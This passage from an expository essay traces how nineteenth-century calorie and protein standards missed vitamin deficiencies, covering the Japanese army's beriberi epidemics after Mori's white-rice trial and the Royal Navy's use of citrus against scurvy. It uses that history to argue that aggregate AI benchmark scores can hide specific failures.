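# Calories, Vitamin Deficiencies and AI Benchmarks: How a Good Total Score Can Miss a Specific Failure

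## How were diets judged before vitamins, and what in AI testing resembles that?

In the late nineteenth century, chemists and physiologists judged a diet mainly by how many calories and how much protein it supplied. They wrote ration standards that set daily targets for both for labourers, soldiers, prisoners and the poor. A diet could meet those targets and still make people ill. People who lived largely on white rice got beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart, and people who went months without fresh food got scurvy, which rots the gums and reopens old wounds. Both are deficiency diseases, caused by too little of a particular nutrient, which is thiamine (vitamin B1) for beriberi and vitamin C for scurvy. The body needs so little of either vitamin that the amount makes no noticeable difference to a diet's calorie count, and no chemist had isolated a vitamin before the twentieth century.

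Experiments on cattle provided some of the clearest evidence that the accepted measures of diet missed something. In *Early Days of Nutrition Research in the United States of America*, Maynard (1962) describes how Stephen Babcock, a chemist at New York's agricultural experiment station in the 1880s, analysed what a cow ate and excreted. Apart from the water and ash, the analyses of the feed and the dung were much alike, and Babcock lost faith in the method. Later, in Wisconsin, he fed one heifer on the maize plant and another on the oat plant. Conventional analysis rated the two rations as equivalent, but the animals' milk production differed markedly. Babcock tested only two heifers, but from 1906 his successors repeated the comparison on a larger scale and added a wheat ration. They again found striking differences in milk and breeding, which the nutritional knowledge of the day could not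 explain.

### How a calorie count works

A food calorie is the heat that warms one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. Scientists also call it a kilocalorie, to distinguish it from a smaller unit based on one gram of water. The French chemist Nicolas Clément defined the unit in the 1820s while lecturing on how steam engines turn heat into work. Hargrove (2007), in *Does the history of food energy units suggest a solution*, traces its arrival among American readers to magazine articles published in 1887 by Wilbur Atwater, a chemist at Wesleyan University. Atwater had trained in Germany and later directed the first federal research on human nutrition.

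To find the energy in a food, a chemist burned a weighed sample in a bomb calorimeter, a sealed vessel of oxygen standing in water, and measured how much the water warmed. This gave the total heat of combustion, but not how much of that energy a person could use, since people do not digest everything they eat and some of what they digest leaves the body only partly burned.

In Munich, Max von Pettenkofer and Carl Voit had built a chamber in which a man could live while they analysed his food, his excreta and the air he breathed. Atwater and the physicist Edward Rosa added a way to measure heat and called the result a respiration calorimeter. *Principles of Nutrition and Nutritive Value of Food* (Atwater, 1902) describes a copper-walled room seven feet long and four feet wide, with a folding bed, a table and a telephone, where a subject stayed for three to twelve days. In one of the early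 runs, according to USDA's *Preliminary Investigations on the Metabolism of Nitrogen and Carbon*, a physicist stayed for all twelve. All the energy left the subject's body as heat when he rested, and part of it left as mechanical work when he worked. In both cases the total matched the energy of the material his body had burned. This showed that the law of conservation of energy held for people, which is why a calorie of food could be counted as a calorie of heat or work.

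From measurements of this sort came the conversion factors. Max Rubner, a student of Voit's, arrived at 4.1 calories for a gram of protein, 4.1 for carbohydrate and 9.3 for fat. Atwater then corrected for digestion more fully. He drew on 97 digestion experiments and, Maynard reports, settled on 4, 8.9 and 4 for protein, fat and carbohydrate, with the fat figure soon rounded to 9. The formula is

energy in calories = (4 × grams of protein) + (9 × grams of fat) + (4 × grams of carbohydrate)

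In Atwater's table of American foods, 100 grams of rice contain 8.0 grams of protein, 0.3 of fat and 79.0 of carbohydrate. The energy is therefore 32.0 + 2.7 + 316.0, or about 351 calories. Ordinary wheat flour, with 11.4 grams of protein, 1.0 of fat and 75.1 of carbohydrate, has nearly the same energy, at 355 calories. The formula includes only these three nutrients, so polishing rice, which strips off the outer layers and most of the thiamine, barely changes its calorie count.

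### The standards and their users

Voit's standard for a man at moderate work, the most quoted, was 118 grams of protein, 56 of fat and 500 of carbohydrate a day. Atwater set his own figures higher because, he argued, Americans worked harder and ate better than Europeans. He fixed the protein and the total energy and let fat and carbohydrate vary, because the body can burn either. The figures below come from Atwater's bulletin, which lists the standards alongside the rations of two armies.

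| Standard or ration, per man per day | Protein (grams) | Energy (calories) |
|---|---|---|
| Voit, moderate work | 118 | 2,965 |
| Voit, hard work | 145 | 3,270 |
| Atwater, no muscular exercise | 90 | 2,450 |
| Atwater, moderately active muscular work | 125 | 3,400 |
| Atwater, very hard muscular work | 175 | 5,500 |
| German army, peacetime | 114 | 2,725 |
| United States Army, peacetime | 120 | 3,730 |

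The energy figures were less certain than they look. *Food and Diet*, Atwater's essay for the Department of Agriculture's 1894 yearbook, lists the same Voit diet at 3,055 calories because Atwater was still using the older factors.

According to TABLE's *Primed for power*, a cultural history of protein, industrialists wanted such numbers to find out how low wages could fall, reformers to separate poverty from bad diet, and administrators to feed prisons and schools. Armies wanted them too, because underfed men made poor recruits. *A text-book of physiological chemistry* gives the diet of prisoners who did no work as 87 grams of protein and 1,667 calories, and recommends average figures for working out the rations of soldiers and labourers. Distillations' *Counting Calories* (2011) reports that brickyard managers consulted Atwater's studies to learn which diets would get the most bricks out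 of each man for the least money. The historian Cullather writes in *The Foreign Policy of the Calorie* that the unit appealed politically because it made the eating habits of whole populations "politically legible".

Calorie and protein figures became popular because they were useful. They gave investigators the first common scale for comparing a Russian peasant's rye bread with an American lawyer's beef, and made it possible to tell who was going short and of what. USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Founding American Nutrition Science* reports that Atwater oversaw more than 300 food surveys covering over 10,000 people. In one of the clearest findings, Black families in the American South who lived largely on corn meal, fat pork and molasses took in 3,270 calories a day, close to Atwater's standard for active work, but only 62 grams of protein, about half his protein standard. In England,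 Rowntree's survey of York found that the average labourer ate less generously than an able-bodied pauper in the city's workhouse, and The Victorian Web notes that Rowntree blamed wages, not drink.

At the prices in Atwater's bulletin, ten cents bought either half a pound of sirloin, with 0.08 pounds of protein and 515 calories, or three and a third pounds of wheat flour, with 0.32 pounds of protein and 5,410 calories. This comparison was useful to a family spending more than half its income on food, but it was biased against fresh vegetables, which ranked as the most expensive source of protein and one of the more expensive sources of energy. Atwater wrote with some exasperation of a Chicago woman, her husband out of work, who had spent part of her few cents on lettuce, which was close to worthless by the measures he had.

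The evidence for the targets was weaker than the evidence for the calorie. Investigators often set a standard by recording what healthy, hard-working men ate and assuming that such men needed that much. TABLE gives the example of Atwater's study of college boat crews, who ate 155 grams of protein a day. Atwater took this as confirmation that hard exercise demands protein, but the crews' coaches had been urging them to eat extra meat, partly because nutritionists recommended it. Around 1900, Russell Chittenden, a physiological chemist at Yale, tested the targets directly. He lived for months on about 40 grams of protein a day, a third of Voit's figure, and felt better for it. He then repeated the trial with soldiers and student athletes. The standards could therefore ask for more protein than people needed while setting no target for vitamins.

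### What the standards did include

Before vitamins were discovered, scientists nearly always judged diets by protein as well as calories, because the body cannot build muscle from starch. Atwater warned that a figure for either one alone gives a very one-sided view of a food's value. The oldest official target included both. University of Utah's *Early scientific studies of nutrition* gives the English government standard of the 1860s as 3,000 calories and 80 grams of protein.

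The chemists also accounted for minerals. Atwater called them indispensable and named calcium phosphate as the basis of bone. In *Dietary Standard For Man In Full Vigor At Moderate Muscular Work*, a chart by Langworthy, Atwater's successor at the Department of Agriculture, estimates daily needs for calcium, magnesium, phosphorus, iron and several others, including only 6 to 12 milligrams of iron. Chemists could find iron, even though the body needs so little, because it stays in the ash when food is burned. Vitamins burn away with the rest of the food, so the small amounts needed don't alone explain why chemists missed them.

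Atwater even suspected that something was missing. In *Food and Diet* he observed that fruits and garden vegetables often do people great good for reasons other than nutriment, perhaps through "vegetable acids or other substances". He then set the matter aside as a medical question and returned to food economy. This seems to me the most instructive moment in these documents, because he had noticed the effect but the table had no column for it, and the advice on what to buy followed the table.

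The mistake was to assume that chemical analysis covered everything that mattered in a food. McCollum recalls in *The Newer Knowledge of Nutrition* that before 1900 students of nutrition relied most on these analyses to judge a food's worth, and used them to tell people how to combine foods. Sometimes this led to backwards conclusions. Atwater found that people absorbed more protein, fat and carbohydrate from finely ground flour, and concluded that leaving the bran and germ in lowered its value. But whole-wheat flour has vitamins, minerals and fibre that white flour lacks, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service.

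Energy and protein were a proxy for good nourishment, meaning that people measured them in its place because the two usually go together. A mixed diet of meat, milk, potatoes and greens that supplies enough calories tends to supply enough vitamins too, and Atwater assumed a diet of that sort when he advised the healthy majority. Calories and protein become a poor guide when people eat only a few cheap or durable foods. Diets were narrowest in armies, prisons and poor households, which were also where officials most wanted a standard. The Japanese army ran a feeding trial in which white rice came out best, and its soldiers continued to get beriberi.

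### Benchmarks and aggregate scores

People who build and evaluate AI systems also need to compare unlike things on one scale. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a thousand exam questions, scored by the percentage a model answers correctly, or a hundred faulty programs, scored by how many the model repairs so that they run correctly. An aggregate score combines results from many questions, tasks or whole benchmarks into one number, most often by averaging them. Even the percentage on a single exam is an aggregate, in which an arithmetic slip and a dangerous error about a drug dose each count as one wrong answer.

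A typical AI index resembles the calorie count partly in its form. Atwater's formula multiplies three quantities by fixed weights and adds them up, and the index does the same with test results. But Atwater's weights of 4, 9 and 4 came from calorimeters and digestion experiments, and an experimenter could check the total against the heat leaving a man's body. The designer of an AI index chooses its weights, and there is no conservation law to check them against. A calorie count accurately measures energy, even though people took it for a measure of nourishment, while it is often less clear what an aggregate AI score measures.

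People use a high score, as they used an adequate ration, as a proxy for a broader judgement, in this case that a model is capable or safe to rely on. Such a score might hide a specific failure, as a satisfactory ration hid a missing vitamin, in two ways. In dilution, the test measures the failure, but averaging it with good results makes it hard to see, much as 3,270 calories a day could distract from the missing protein in a diet of corn meal and pork. In omission, the test does not measure the failure at all, so no breakdown of the score can show it, just as no table of energy and protein could show a lack of thiamine.

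When a total score hides a failure through dilution, publishing the separate results can reveal it. Omission requires a new test, which nobody will build until they suspect the failure. Beriberi is a good example of omission. Scurvy fits less easily, since sailors and physicians had a remedy for it long before anyone judged food by the calorie.

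## How did the ration that scored best leave an army with beriberi?

In 1889 a Japanese army doctor measured what soldiers absorbed from three diets, and the army's usual ration of white rice scored highest on both energy and protein. By then the navy had nearly eliminated beriberi by abandoning a similar ration. The army kept sending white rice to its troops in the field, and tens of thousands of them developed beriberi over two wars.

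### What milling removes

Beriberi has two main forms. In the dry form, the nerves fail, so the legs lose feeling and their muscles waste away. In the wet form, the heart fails and fluid swells the limbs, often shortly before death. The body stores little thiamine and uses it up fast (Nakayama, 2021, *Rice, beriberi, and Meiji Japan*), so people need a steady supply from food.

Polishing rice removes its outer layers and most of its thiamine, but millers and quartermasters had sound reasons for preferring polished rice. The outer layers attract insects and go mouldy, so rice without them keeps and travels better. White rice was also prestigious. According to *Beriberi, Military Medicine, and Medical Authority in Prewar Japan* (Bay, 2008), the army made up for compulsory service by offering recruits as much white rice as they could eat, which many had never had at home.

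In *高木兼寛と森林太郎の医学研究のパラダイムについて*, a Japanese study of the beriberi dispute, Matsuda (2003) puts the healthy ratio at one part thiamine to 500,000 parts carbohydrate. The soldiers on white rice in the army's trial ate 534 grams of carbohydrate a day, so by that ratio each needed about one milligram of thiamine a day. An extra bowl of white rice gave a soldier more calories but also increased his need for thiamine, while supplying very little of it.

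### Takaki's ships

Takaki Kanehiro, a naval doctor, came home in 1880 from five years at St Thomas's Hospital in London. At the time, about a third of the navy got beriberi each year. In 1882 Japan sent warships to Korea, where they faced a Chinese squadron. Nakayama reports that 195 of the 330 men aboard one of the Japanese ships had the disease.

Takaki compared housing, clothing and food across the Japanese navy. Prisoners suffered most from beriberi and officers least, which made him suspect the quality of the meals (Sugiyama and Seita, *Kanehiro Takaki and the control of beriberi in the Japanese Navy*, James Lind Library, 2013). The navy issued rice but gave sailors cash for the rest of their food. Many sent the cash home and ate poorly (Matsui and Murakami, *Rare Diseases and Medical Institutions in Meiji Japan*, 2021).

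Takaki analysed the meals by their ratio of nitrogen to carbon. Protein, fat and carbohydrate all contain carbon, but only protein contains nitrogen, so a low ratio means little protein relative to fat and carbohydrate. The ratio was about 1:15.5 in the diet of healthy adults and ranged from 1:17 to 1:32 in sailors' meals. Beriberi almost always appeared when there were more than 28 parts carbon to one part nitrogen. Takaki concluded that a lack of protein caused the disease. The army later used the same kind of chemical analysis against him, but he had also compared his results with the number of sick men.

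The training ship Ryujo left Japan in December 1882 for New Zealand, Chile, Peru and Hawaii. Its sailors lived mainly on white rice, and their meals had a nitrogen-to-carbon ratio of 1:28. Of the 376 men aboard, 169 developed beriberi and 25 died. The ship had to stop in Hawaii because too few men could work it, and the sick recovered after the ship took on meat and vegetables. Takaki then persuaded the government to send another ship, the Tsukuba, along the same route in February 1884 with a richer diet. He aimed for a ratio of 1:15, though Matsuda gives 1:17 for the voyage. The Tsukuba returned in November with 14 cases among 333 men and no deaths. At least 12 of the 14 had refused the meat and milk.

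The Ryujo had more beriberi than the Tsukuba even when both ships were on the old diet. *Meta-analysis of Shipboard Experiments by Kanehiro Takaki* (Kido, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) lists the cases on every ship before and after the navy changed its food, using somewhat smaller crew counts. In 1883, before the change, the Tsukuba had 32 cases among 262 men and the Ryujo had 161 among 278. In 1884, after the change, the Ryujo still had 102 cases among 294. Some of the gap between the two famous voyages may therefore have come from the ships or their duties.

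Kido and colleagues also pooled 16 ships and 8 shore units, where 27 per cent of the men fell ill in 1883 and 14 per cent in 1884. The pooled odds ratio was 0.38 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.52), so the odds of illness fell by a little over 60 per cent. This effect is large, though smaller than the difference between the Ryujo and the Tsukuba. The army's figures are evidence against a nationwide decline in beriberi as the explanation. Matsui and Murakami report 241 new cases per thousand men in the army in 1883 and 265 in 1884, so the army's rate rose while the navy's fell by nearly half.

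The improved diet of 1884 included bread, which some sailors smuggled out of the galley and threw overboard. Takaki replaced the bread with barley, mixed in equal parts with the rice. Bay dates the switch to 1884, while Nakayama and Matsui and Murakami place it in early 1885. Traditional Japanese doctors had long prescribed barley and red beans for beriberi, and Takaki knew their methods.

| Year | Navy's main ration | Men | Beriberi cases | Cases per thousand | Deaths |
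|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | White rice | 4,528 | 1,485 | 328 | 32 |
| 1879 | White rice | 5,081 | 1,978 | 389 | 57 |
| 1880 | White rice | 4,956 | 1,725 | 348 | 27 |
| 1881 | White rice | 4,641 | 1,163 | 251 | 30 |
| 1882 | White rice | 4,769 | 1,929 | 404 | 51 |
| 1883 | White rice | 5,346 | 1,236 | 231 | 49 |
| 1884 | Western-style food | 5,638 | 718 | 127 | 8 |
| 1885 | Rice and barley | 6,918 | 41 | 6 | 0 |
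| 1886 | Rice and barley | 8,475 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |

### The right food for the wrong reason

Takaki took these figures as proof that a lack of protein caused beriberi. His remedy worked anyway because, as Sugiyama and Seita explain, diets with more protein tend to contain more thiamine too. Meat, beans and barley supplied both, so protein was a good enough proxy for thiamine when choosing sailors' food.

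The theory that beriberi came from a lack of protein failed a laboratory test. In the mid-1880s Osawa Kenji, professor of physiology at Tokyo, measured how much protein people absorbed from white rice and barley, as Matsuda describes in *高木兼寛の脚気栄養説についての一，二の問題* (2006). People absorbed 80 per cent of the 8.2 grams of protein in 100 grams of white rice, or 6.6 grams. Barley contained 11.7 grams, but they absorbed only 47 per cent of it, or 5.5 grams. A sailor who swapped rice for the same weight of barley would therefore have absorbed less protein.

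Osawa had shown that if barley prevented beriberi, something other than its protein must be responsible. But he concluded that nobody needed to eat barley. A year later he told Takaki that a student living in his house had caught beriberi and recovered on barley, yet he still did not follow this up. Takaki said he saw no need to investigate further so long as the disease did not occur. Instead, Dutch researchers in Java, working with chickens, looked for the missing substance in the part of the rice that millers threw away.

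### Mori's trial

Mori Rintarō, an army doctor later famous as the novelist Mori Ōgai, went to Germany in 1884 with orders to study soldiers' food. His first essay from there compared Japanese meals with Voit's ration standard and found that a rice diet could meet it. Matsuda notes that Mori expressly declined in that essay to discuss whether rice had anything to do with beriberi. When the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger proposed a lower protein requirement, Mori used it to attack Takaki's case for Western food. Chittenden's trials later showed that Mori was nearer the truth than Takaki about how much protein people need.

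He then moved from protein to energy. Rubner had argued that protein, fat and carbohydrate could replace one another in the body according to the calories they supplied. If so, a starchy diet could be as good as a meaty one. Bay quotes Mori's conclusion that a diet's value depended on "the fixed amount of energy", not the amount of protein.

In 1889 Mori put the army's ration to the test at its medical school in Tokyo. He took about six soldiers for each of three diets and fed each group for eight days. The first ate the standard ration of white rice with side dishes such as miso, tofu and fish, from 12 to 19 August. The second had the same side dishes with a mixture of rice and barley, from 15 to 22 October. The third ate a Western diet, mainly bread and meat, from 13 to 20 December. Mori measured the protein, fat and carbohydrate in the food and in the men's waste, and took the difference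 as the amount they had absorbed. Then he converted these amounts to calories with Rubner's factors. For white rice the sum is

(4.1 × 71.0) + (9.3 × 14.7) + (4.1 × 525.0) = 291.1 + 136.7 + 2,152.5 = 2,580.3 calories

The total in Matsuda's summary of the trial is 2,580.7, and rounding explains the difference. The same calculation gives the energy figures for the other diets, also to within half a calorie.

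| Diet, average per man per day | Protein, fat and carbohydrate eaten (grams) | Protein absorbed (grams) | Fat absorbed (grams) | Carbohydrate absorbed (grams) | Energy absorbed (calories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rice | 633.4 | 71.0 | 14.7 | 525.0 | 2,580.7 |
| Rice with barley | 566.5 | 55.5 | 12.6 | 459.4 | 2,228.2 |
| Western | 541.4 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 426.8 | 2,209.7 |

White rice supplied 371 more calories a day than the Western diet and 352 more than the barley mixture. It also supplied the most protein. Mori checked this by comparing the nitrogen the men ate with the nitrogen they excreted. The men on white rice were retaining nitrogen, while the others were losing it. Anyone who judged the three diets by energy or protein would have picked white rice.

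Takaki's own theory would not have helped much, because the ration that caused beriberi and the one that prevented it were also almost the same by his measure. Matsuda converts Takaki's healthy nitrogen ratio to about one part protein for every four of carbohydrate. The food Mori's men ate had a ratio of 1:6.3 with white rice and 1:6.1 with rice and barley. The Western diet, at 1:5.6, was also well short of the target.

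Matsuda points out a basic flaw in the trial, which is that the men could eat as much as they liked. They preferred white rice and ate more of it, so the trial largely measured their appetite. By the figures above, the men absorbed 4.07 calories per gram of protein, fat and carbohydrate on white rice and 4.08 on the Western diet, so the two diets would have matched if the men had eaten equal amounts. Rice with barley supplied 3.93 calories a gram, so it would still have come last, but by only about a quarter as much. Researchers who study vitamin deficiency in animals now guard against this error by giving the comparison group only as much food as the deficient group chooses to eat.

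Mori also ran the diets in different months, so a change in the weather could have affected how much the men ate. But these defects matter far less for understanding beriberi than his failure to measure it. Eight days would also have been too short. In 1921 Ōmori Kenta of Keiō University and his colleagues ate food without vitamin B, and Bay reports that their first symptoms took between seven and nineteen days to appear and that they had full beriberi by the fortieth day. Even if Mori had weighed the food perfectly, served equal portions and run all three diets in the same week, white rice would still have looked harmless. His results filled some thirty pages of tables, but even a close reading could not have revealed the danger because they included no measure of beriberi.

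### Toki's regiments

Other army doctors were counting beriberi patients. In 1884 Horiuchi Toshikuni, who ran the army's hospital in Osaka, learned that beriberi had dropped sharply in prisons that replaced rice with barley. He gave the troops there barley against the wishes of his superiors in Tokyo, and other commands copied him. Matsui and Murakami give the rate for the army in Japan as 265 new cases per thousand men in 1884, 35 in 1886 and 1.2 in 1892.

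In Tokyo, the surgeon Toki Yorinori recorded new beriberi cases in four regiments of the Imperial Guard as their rations changed between 1885 and 1890. The First Regiment switched to rice with barley and stayed on it. The Second and Third ate barley for about a year, then went back to white rice from early 1887 to early 1889. In that period the Second Regiment had 87 new cases and the Third had 233. Nine of these men died and 63 left the Guard because of the illness. Over the same two years, the First Regiment's new cases fell to single figures. Cases in the Second and Third also fell when they returned to barley.

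Toki did not assign soldiers to regiments at random, and he may not have planned every change of diet. Matsui and Murakami report that another doctor, Ogata Koreyoshi, had given the Guard barley in 1886 and left the army in February 1887 after quarrelling with his superiors about it. White rice returned to the two regiments around that time, so a change of command may explain part of what now looks like an experiment. Toki's comparison is still much better evidence about beriberi than Mori's. The regiments belonged to the same force and ate different rations at the same time, the study lasted for years, and Toki measured the disease the army wanted to prevent.

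### Two wars

Much of the army ate barley in peacetime and had little beriberi, but in wartime the central command took over supply and sent polished rice. *Efficacy vs. Ideology*, a study of the army's food therapies, describes how the Medical Bureau repeatedly tolerated barley in local units, then restored the official white rice when war came.

Fighting killed 826 Japanese soldiers in the 1894–95 war with China, by Nakayama's count. Estimates of the army's losses to beriberi vary widely. Bay gives 30,126 cases and 1,860 deaths. Matsui and Murakami, working from the army's official medical history, give 41,431 cases and 4,064 deaths, including men who never reached a hospital. Nakayama gives 66,956 cases and 10,436 deaths. The navy, with some 11,000 to 13,000 men, had 46 cases and three deaths over the two years, according to Matsui and Murakami, though Bay says it had none.

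The worst outbreak followed in Taiwan, which Japan occupied in 1895. About 90 per cent of the garrison got beriberi that year, and 2,104 men died of it. Toki arrived as chief medical officer in early 1896 and added barley to the ration against orders. The rate fell to under 19 per cent that year and to less than 1 per cent by 1901. The army suspended him for disobedience as soon as he returned to Tokyo.

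The army had more beriberi in the war with Russia in 1904–05, but how much more depends on the source. Bay gives about 250,000 cases and over 27,000 deaths, and Matsuda's figures are similar. Nakayama attributes these totals to the press and gives official figures of 97,572 cases and 3,956 deaths. The army's medical history, as Matsui and Murakami report it, lists 161,954 cases and 5,896 deaths, plus 22,800 patients whose outcome is given only as "accident". If all of them died, the total is 28,696 deaths, close to the press figure. But the records from the war with China list 3,591 malaria patients under the same label, compared with 665 malaria deaths. The label probably covered other outcomes too, so the higher count of beriberi deaths is doubtful. The navy had 111 cases in the same two years.

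Sources also disagree about when barley reached the troops. Nakayama writes that the war minister, Terauchi Masatake, who had eaten barley since taking it for beriberi as a young man, ordered it to the front in about March 1905. Koike Masanao, the army's chief medical officer in the field, said after the war that he began sending barley in the summer of 1904, when cases mounted. In 1907 an anonymous critic in a medical newspaper replied that soldiers had received at most six *momme* a day, about 22 grams. Matsui and Murakami add that even the full mixture Koike claimed to have ordered would have contained only 0.9 milligrams of thiamine, too little for a soldier. Some units that ate barley therefore still had beriberi, and doctors who doubted the remedy could cite them as evidence.

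### How much the calorie result mattered

The army's opposition to barley began before Mori's trial. In 1885, four years earlier, the senior army doctor Ishiguro Tadanori published a book denying that food was the main cause of beriberi. That same year Ogata Masanori, a professor at Tokyo, announced that he had found the bacillus that caused it. The bacteriologist Kitasato Shibasaburō soon showed that Ogata's work was faulty, but the idea was plausible. Bacteriologists were then finding the causes of one disease after another, and beriberi struck in summer, in cities and in crowded barracks. By Bay's count, eighteen doctors around the world claimed to have discovered a beriberi bacillus between 1880 and 1910. Ishiguro asked why, if rice was to blame, a people who had eaten it for thousands of years were not all ill, and why the disease mainly struck young men in dormitories and barracks.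 Part of the answer is that these men ate a great deal of polished rice and little else, but nobody could have used a table of calories and protein to prove to him that this diet made them ill.

The trial did not stop regiments from serving barley in peacetime, since the army's beriberi rate kept falling after Mori published it in 1890. Its influence shows in the war with China, when Ishiguro, by then head of the Medical Bureau, controlled the ration and cited the trial when he turned down requests for barley. When Toki changed the food in Taiwan, Ishiguro replied that white rice had been "proven through experiments at the Army Medical School to be second to none". Toki answered in a newspaper that the navy had more than ten years of experience with barley, while the army was relying on an experiment from many years before. In 1897 Koike, soon to take over the Bureau, was still telling audiences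 that Mori's tests had shown white rice to be the best-absorbed and most strengthening food.

Matsuda argues that the army used the trial as absolute proof that its ration was sound, and that this led to the wartime epidemics. The first claim is well supported, but the second overstates the trial's role, because the men who cited it had already made up their minds on other grounds. The high score for white rice let them present their refusal to act as a scientific finding.

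Some of those grounds had little to do with science. The army had modelled its medicine on Germany's, and the navy had followed Britain's. Ishiguro had also spent years keeping traditional doctors out of the army, and barley was their best-known treatment for beriberi. Adopting it would have meant admitting that they had been right about the disease. Matsui and Murakami stress that in both services the outgoing medical director in effect named his successor. In their mathematical model, two candidates each hold private evidence about rice and barley, and they benefit only if they get the job and choose the right policy. Copying the director is always a stable strategy, however good their evidence is. Both candidates will act honestly on what they know only if the abler one's evidence outweighs the director's and the rival's combined. Ishiguro said he had picked Koike for his loyalty. In the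 navy, Takaki bypassed his superior by going to the emperor and still got the post. The model fits both cases, but two cases are a weak test of it.

Barley also posed practical difficulties. Koike said that it bred insects and was hard to mix with rice in fixed proportions at the front. These problems may explain some delay in 1904, but not why Ishiguro opposed barley for the garrison in Taiwan after the fighting there had ended.

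Mori's best argument, made in about 1889, was that beriberi could have declined in the navy when the food changed without declining because of it. He proposed dividing a body of troops in two, housing both halves in the same place under the same conditions, and giving one barley and the other rice. Kido and colleagues judge this criticism fair, because Takaki had compared ships that sailed in different years, but they add that a weakness in a study's design does not make its result false. Mori's own trial also failed to meet his standard, because it tested one diet in August and the next in October. Toki's regiments came close to meeting it. Matsuda remarks that the two services did too, once the navy ate barley and the army in the field ate rice.

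Mori did not accept these comparisons. In 1901 he argued that beriberi had declined in the army by chance, since it had also declined in the Dutch East Indies, where no one had copied the Japanese ration. Matsuda replies that the decline there came at a different time and that diet had caused it too. In 1908, after the losses in the war with Russia, the government set up a national council to find the cause of beriberi and made Mori its chairman. The council had sections for bacteriology, chemistry, physiology and autopsy, clinical practice, and history and statistics, but none for diet.

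## Why did scurvy return after its cure was known?

Scurvy came back in the second half of the nineteenth century for two reasons, only the first of which resembles the story of the ration standards. Babies in prosperous homes got it from heated milk and manufactured foods, on which they could gain weight normally while taking in very little vitamin C. Sailors and polar explorers got it after the Royal Navy replaced lemon juice, which worked, with a weaker remedy that went by the same name.

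The body needs vitamin C to make collagen, the protein that holds skin, bone and blood vessels together. Most mammals make the vitamin, but people have to eat it. When it runs out, small blood vessels leak, the gums swell and bleed, dark spots spread over the legs, and the patient grows so weak that slight exertion can kill. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (Chick, Hume and colleagues, 1918) reports that clear symptoms can take four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. Crews in the age of sail often fell ill sooner, probably because many men were already short of the vitamin when they left port.

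### Lind's trial

Sailors found the cure several times before anyone tested it. Vasco da Gama's crew fell ill off East Africa on the voyage to India that began in 1497, ate oranges bought from local traders, and recovered within six days. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) notes that da Gama thanked God and the good air, while his men asked for oranges the next time they were ill. English captains and ships' surgeons were recommending lemons by the early 1600s, but they also recommended many other remedies, and nobody had compared them.

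James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, compared six remedies for scurvy on HMS Salisbury in 1747. On an earlier ten-week cruise, 80 of the ship's 350 men had developed the disease. *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of Lind's 1753 treatise, describes how he chose twelve patients whose cases were as similar as he could find. They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same food, which included sweetened gruel, mutton broth, puddings, barley and rice. He divided them into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy for two weeks. The pair given oranges and lemons had them for only six days because the supply ran out.

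| Remedy | Dose for each man | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges and lemons | Two oranges and a lemon a day | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| Cider | A quart a day | Gums, weakness and appetite somewhat better |
| Elixir of vitriol (sulphuric acid with alcohol and spices) | 25 drops three times a day, and a gargle | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
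| Vinegar | Two spoonfuls three times a day, also in food and a gargle | No marked change |
| Sea water | Half a pint a day | No marked change |
| Paste of garlic, mustard seed and horseradish | A nutmeg-sized piece three times a day, with barley water soured with tamarinds | No marked change |

Lind judged the remedies in the last three rows by comparing the men who took them with other scurvy patients on board, who had taken only mild laxatives or a cough medicine, and he saw little difference. Lloyd writes in *The Conquest of Scurvy* that most of the men who did not get citrus died, but Lind reports no deaths.

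Only two men received each remedy, so luck could have affected the result. If the remedies had made no difference, there would still have been a 1 in 66 chance that the two men given citrus recovered best. Lind also chose the pairs himself and gave sea water to two of the sickest men. After six days the first citrus patient still had spots and unsound gums. Even so, both citrus patients recovered so quickly that the trial is good evidence for oranges and lemons, especially alongside the earlier reports from sea.

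The trial also produced evidence that acidity was probably not what made lemons cure scurvy, and this evidence became important a century later. Five of the six remedies were sour, but only the citrus fruit worked quickly. Two men who had vinegar in their food, medicine and gargle for a fortnight hardly improved.

Lind concluded that oranges and lemons were the most effective remedy for scurvy at sea, but not that the disease came from the lack of them. He rejected the 1734 proposal by John Bachstrom, a physician in Holland, that going without fresh vegetables was the sole cause. Ancient towns had survived months of siege without greens, he argued, and no ancient writer described scurvy there. Many Scottish Highlanders also ate no greens for five or six months of the year and stayed well. (Fresh milk and meat contain some vitamin C, which may explain the Highlanders.) In *A Treatise of the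 Scurvy*, a long book with only a few pages on the trial, Lind blamed moist air, damp lodgings and heavy food. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that he thought of scurvy as a failure of digestion. Someone who believed that lemons corrected the effects of damp had no reason to suspect that they contained a substance that careless handling could destroy.

### How the navy came to use lemon juice

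Fresh fruit rotted on long voyages, so Lind himself recommended a concentrate called rob, made by heating the juice close to boiling for several hours. He expected it to stay effective for years, but heating destroys much of the vitamin C. Tröhler reports in a history for the James Lind Library that later observers could find no benefit in the concentrate.

James Cook then made the wrong remedy famous. He lost no men to scurvy on his voyage of 1772–75, but he had used many precautions at once, including sauerkraut, a clean ship, fresh vegetables wherever he could land, and wort, an infusion of malt. Malt contains only a trace of vitamin C. Cook nevertheless recommended it to John Pringle, the president of the Royal Society, who already favoured it. He also told Pringle that he had no great opinion of rob. Cook was probably right about the rob he had been given, but his judgement counted against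 lemons.

Naval doctors gathered better evidence in the wars that followed, when they began to count cases across whole fleets. By one account, a squadron carrying lemon juice preserved with alcohol rather than boiled down reached Madras free of scurvy in 1793, after nineteen weeks without stopping at a port. In 1795 the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to issue the juice generally, and from 1799 every naval ship on foreign service had to serve each man about an ounce a day after two weeks at sea. According to an essay on the site Idle Words, the main naval hospital, Haslar, admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810.

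The navy had a working remedy for scurvy about twenty-five years before Clément defined the calorie and almost a century before Atwater wrote about it. The navy chose lemon juice because doctors had counted how many men fell ill.

### From lemon to lime

Sailors called both lemon and lime juice "lime juice". Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Idle Words attributes the change mainly to a preference for British plantations. Lloyd suggests that limes were cheaper but admits that the reason is hard to establish.

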